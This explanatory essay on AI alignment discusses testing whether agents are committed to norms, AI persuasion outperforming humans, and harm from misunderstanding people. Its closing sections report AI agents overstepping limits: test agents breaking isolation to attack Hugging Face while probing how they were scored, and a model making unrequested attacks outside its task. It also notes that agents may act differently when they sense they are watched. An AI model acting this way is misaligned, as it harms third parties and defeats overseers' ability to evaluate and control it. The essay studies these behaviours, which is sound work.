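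If an agent can behave well because it cares or because it is pretending to, people need a way to tell which. The philosopher Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test of whether an AI system is committed to a norm or merely conforms to it. A committed agent may break the norm by mistake, but it accepts criticism and tries to do better. Counting violations, as Hadfield's measure of normative compliance does, can't distinguish commitment from conformity, because an agent that merely conforms may have a perfect record.

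Fleig-Goldstein argues that an agent is committed to a norm if, and only if, it can find the best remaining way to follow the norm when its working conditions change. He would test for commitment by changing those conditions. Suppose an agent always emails a file's owner to ask before deleting the file, and someone then disables its email. A committed agent might ask the manager to pass on the question, or it might leave the file alone. An agent that had only learned a routine might skip the email and delete the file.

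The strength of a commitment depends on what it takes to break it. One vegan eats meat when hungry at a restaurant with no other food, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. Fleig-Goldstein counts one agent as more committed than another only if every condition that breaks the first agent's commitment also breaks the second's, and some other condition breaks only the second's. If one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to social awkwardness, neither counts as more committed.

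The test can also show which norm someone accepts. Suppose two people would both eat meat to survive, but one believes this is wrong and the other believes survival is a legitimate exception. More willpower might stop the first person from eating meat, but it would make no difference to the second. The same reasoning could help explain why an agent deletes a file in an emergency. It may have failed to follow the office's norm, or it may have learned a norm with an exception.

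The test is hard to interpret because an agent may adapt for selfish reasons. An agent that asks owners about their files only to avoid trouble will also look for another way to ask when its email stops working. To expose this motive, testers have to make the agent believe that nobody will find out if it doesn't ask. Fleig-Goldstein discusses Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible and so removes the usual reason to behave. But an agent that understands its testers well may realise that they can still see what it does, so a better understanding of people makes it harder to check whether an agent is committed to treating them well.

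The test also identifies commitment to any goal, including winning at chess, so an agent can pass it without being kind. Fleig-Goldstein relies on behaviour because he doesn't expect researchers to read an AI's beliefs and desires from its internal workings in the foreseeable future. The experiments that located a character's belief inside a language model don't contradict this, because they didn't show what the model itself wants.

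### Persuasion for any cause

Social skill can serve good and bad ends, and persuasion is a clear case. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved it:

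| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the proposals themselves. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The extra point they gained could be due to chance.

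In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Most of these effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' effect on donations was still detectable.

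None of the experiments tested a harmful aim, but false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, which suggests that a dishonest persuader would do well. Whether participants thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Participants therefore did little to keep persuaders honest, and whether an AI told the truth depended on how people had built and instructed it.

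The study is weaker evidence about what an AI gains from understanding people. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead mainly to how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Human persuaders who relied on stories or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. However, the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, so it may have made little use of what it knew about the other person.

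Slater and colleagues' tests give more direct evidence that understanding people can help an agent deceive them, since GPT-5 was good at giving characters false beliefs. However, the characters were fictional and the instructions called for deception, so the tests show that GPT-5 can do this but not that it is inclined to.

### Good intentions without understanding

An agent that means well can still do harm if it misunderstands people. Suppose the agent on the shared drive gives great weight to Priya's interests. It reads her automatic reply, concludes that she wants no messages while she is on leave, and doesn't tell her that the archive server will be wiped on Friday. She would have wanted it to interrupt her. Caring about her more would only make the agent more careful not to disturb her.

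Ignorance also explains many failures in tests, including most of Sol's in the café experiments. Someone who blamed all of Sol's violations on indifference would have tried to fix its motives, when it mostly needed information. People who say that caring is the hard part of alignment can be right about the most capable future systems and still underestimate how much harm current systems do by mistake.

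A capable agent is more likely to correct a lack of understanding than a lack of concern. An agent that cares about Priya has a reason to find out what she wants, as the robot in an assistance game does, but one that knows what she wants and doesn't care has no similar reason to start caring. Finding out takes time, though, and even an agent that cares could permanently delete her renders before it learns that she wants to keep them.

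### Misreading a limit or disregarding it

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

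The agents could have had this motive whether or not they misread what they were allowed to do. In a hacking test, an agent might assume that any system it can reach is part of the exercise. Or it might know that a real company is off limits and attack anyway because it gives more weight to its score. The unauthorised messages are slight evidence that the agents disregarded the limits, but an agent could use a channel because it works, without considering whether anyone had approved it. Different agents may also have had different reasons. It would be useful to know whether the 500 or so that stayed out of the attack thought it was forbidden or just weren't interested.

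The agents' interest in scoring does suggest that they were trying to learn what their evaluators measured, which is not the same as what the evaluators wanted. The agent on the shared drive similarly learns that the manager looks only at the percentage figure.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, observed similar behaviour in a simulation. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

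The comparison is evidence against the idea that more capable models automatically show more restraint. It doesn't show that Astra cares less than Sol about staying within limits, because the figures include only completed attacks, and Sol may have tried more often and failed. We also can't tell from the rates whether Astra thought the other targets were permitted, or whether it recognised that it was in a simulation and concluded that nobody could be hurt.

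Researchers could learn more if, before each run, they asked the model which targets it is permitted to attack. If it answers wrongly, it has misread the limits. If it answers correctly and then attacks a forbidden target, it may be disregarding the limits, but it may also have failed to apply what it knew, as models often do with familiar norms. Reminding it of the limit just before it acts would help separate these explanations. A model that had overlooked the limit should then stop, although one that was disregarding it might stop too, because a reminder suggests that it is being watched.
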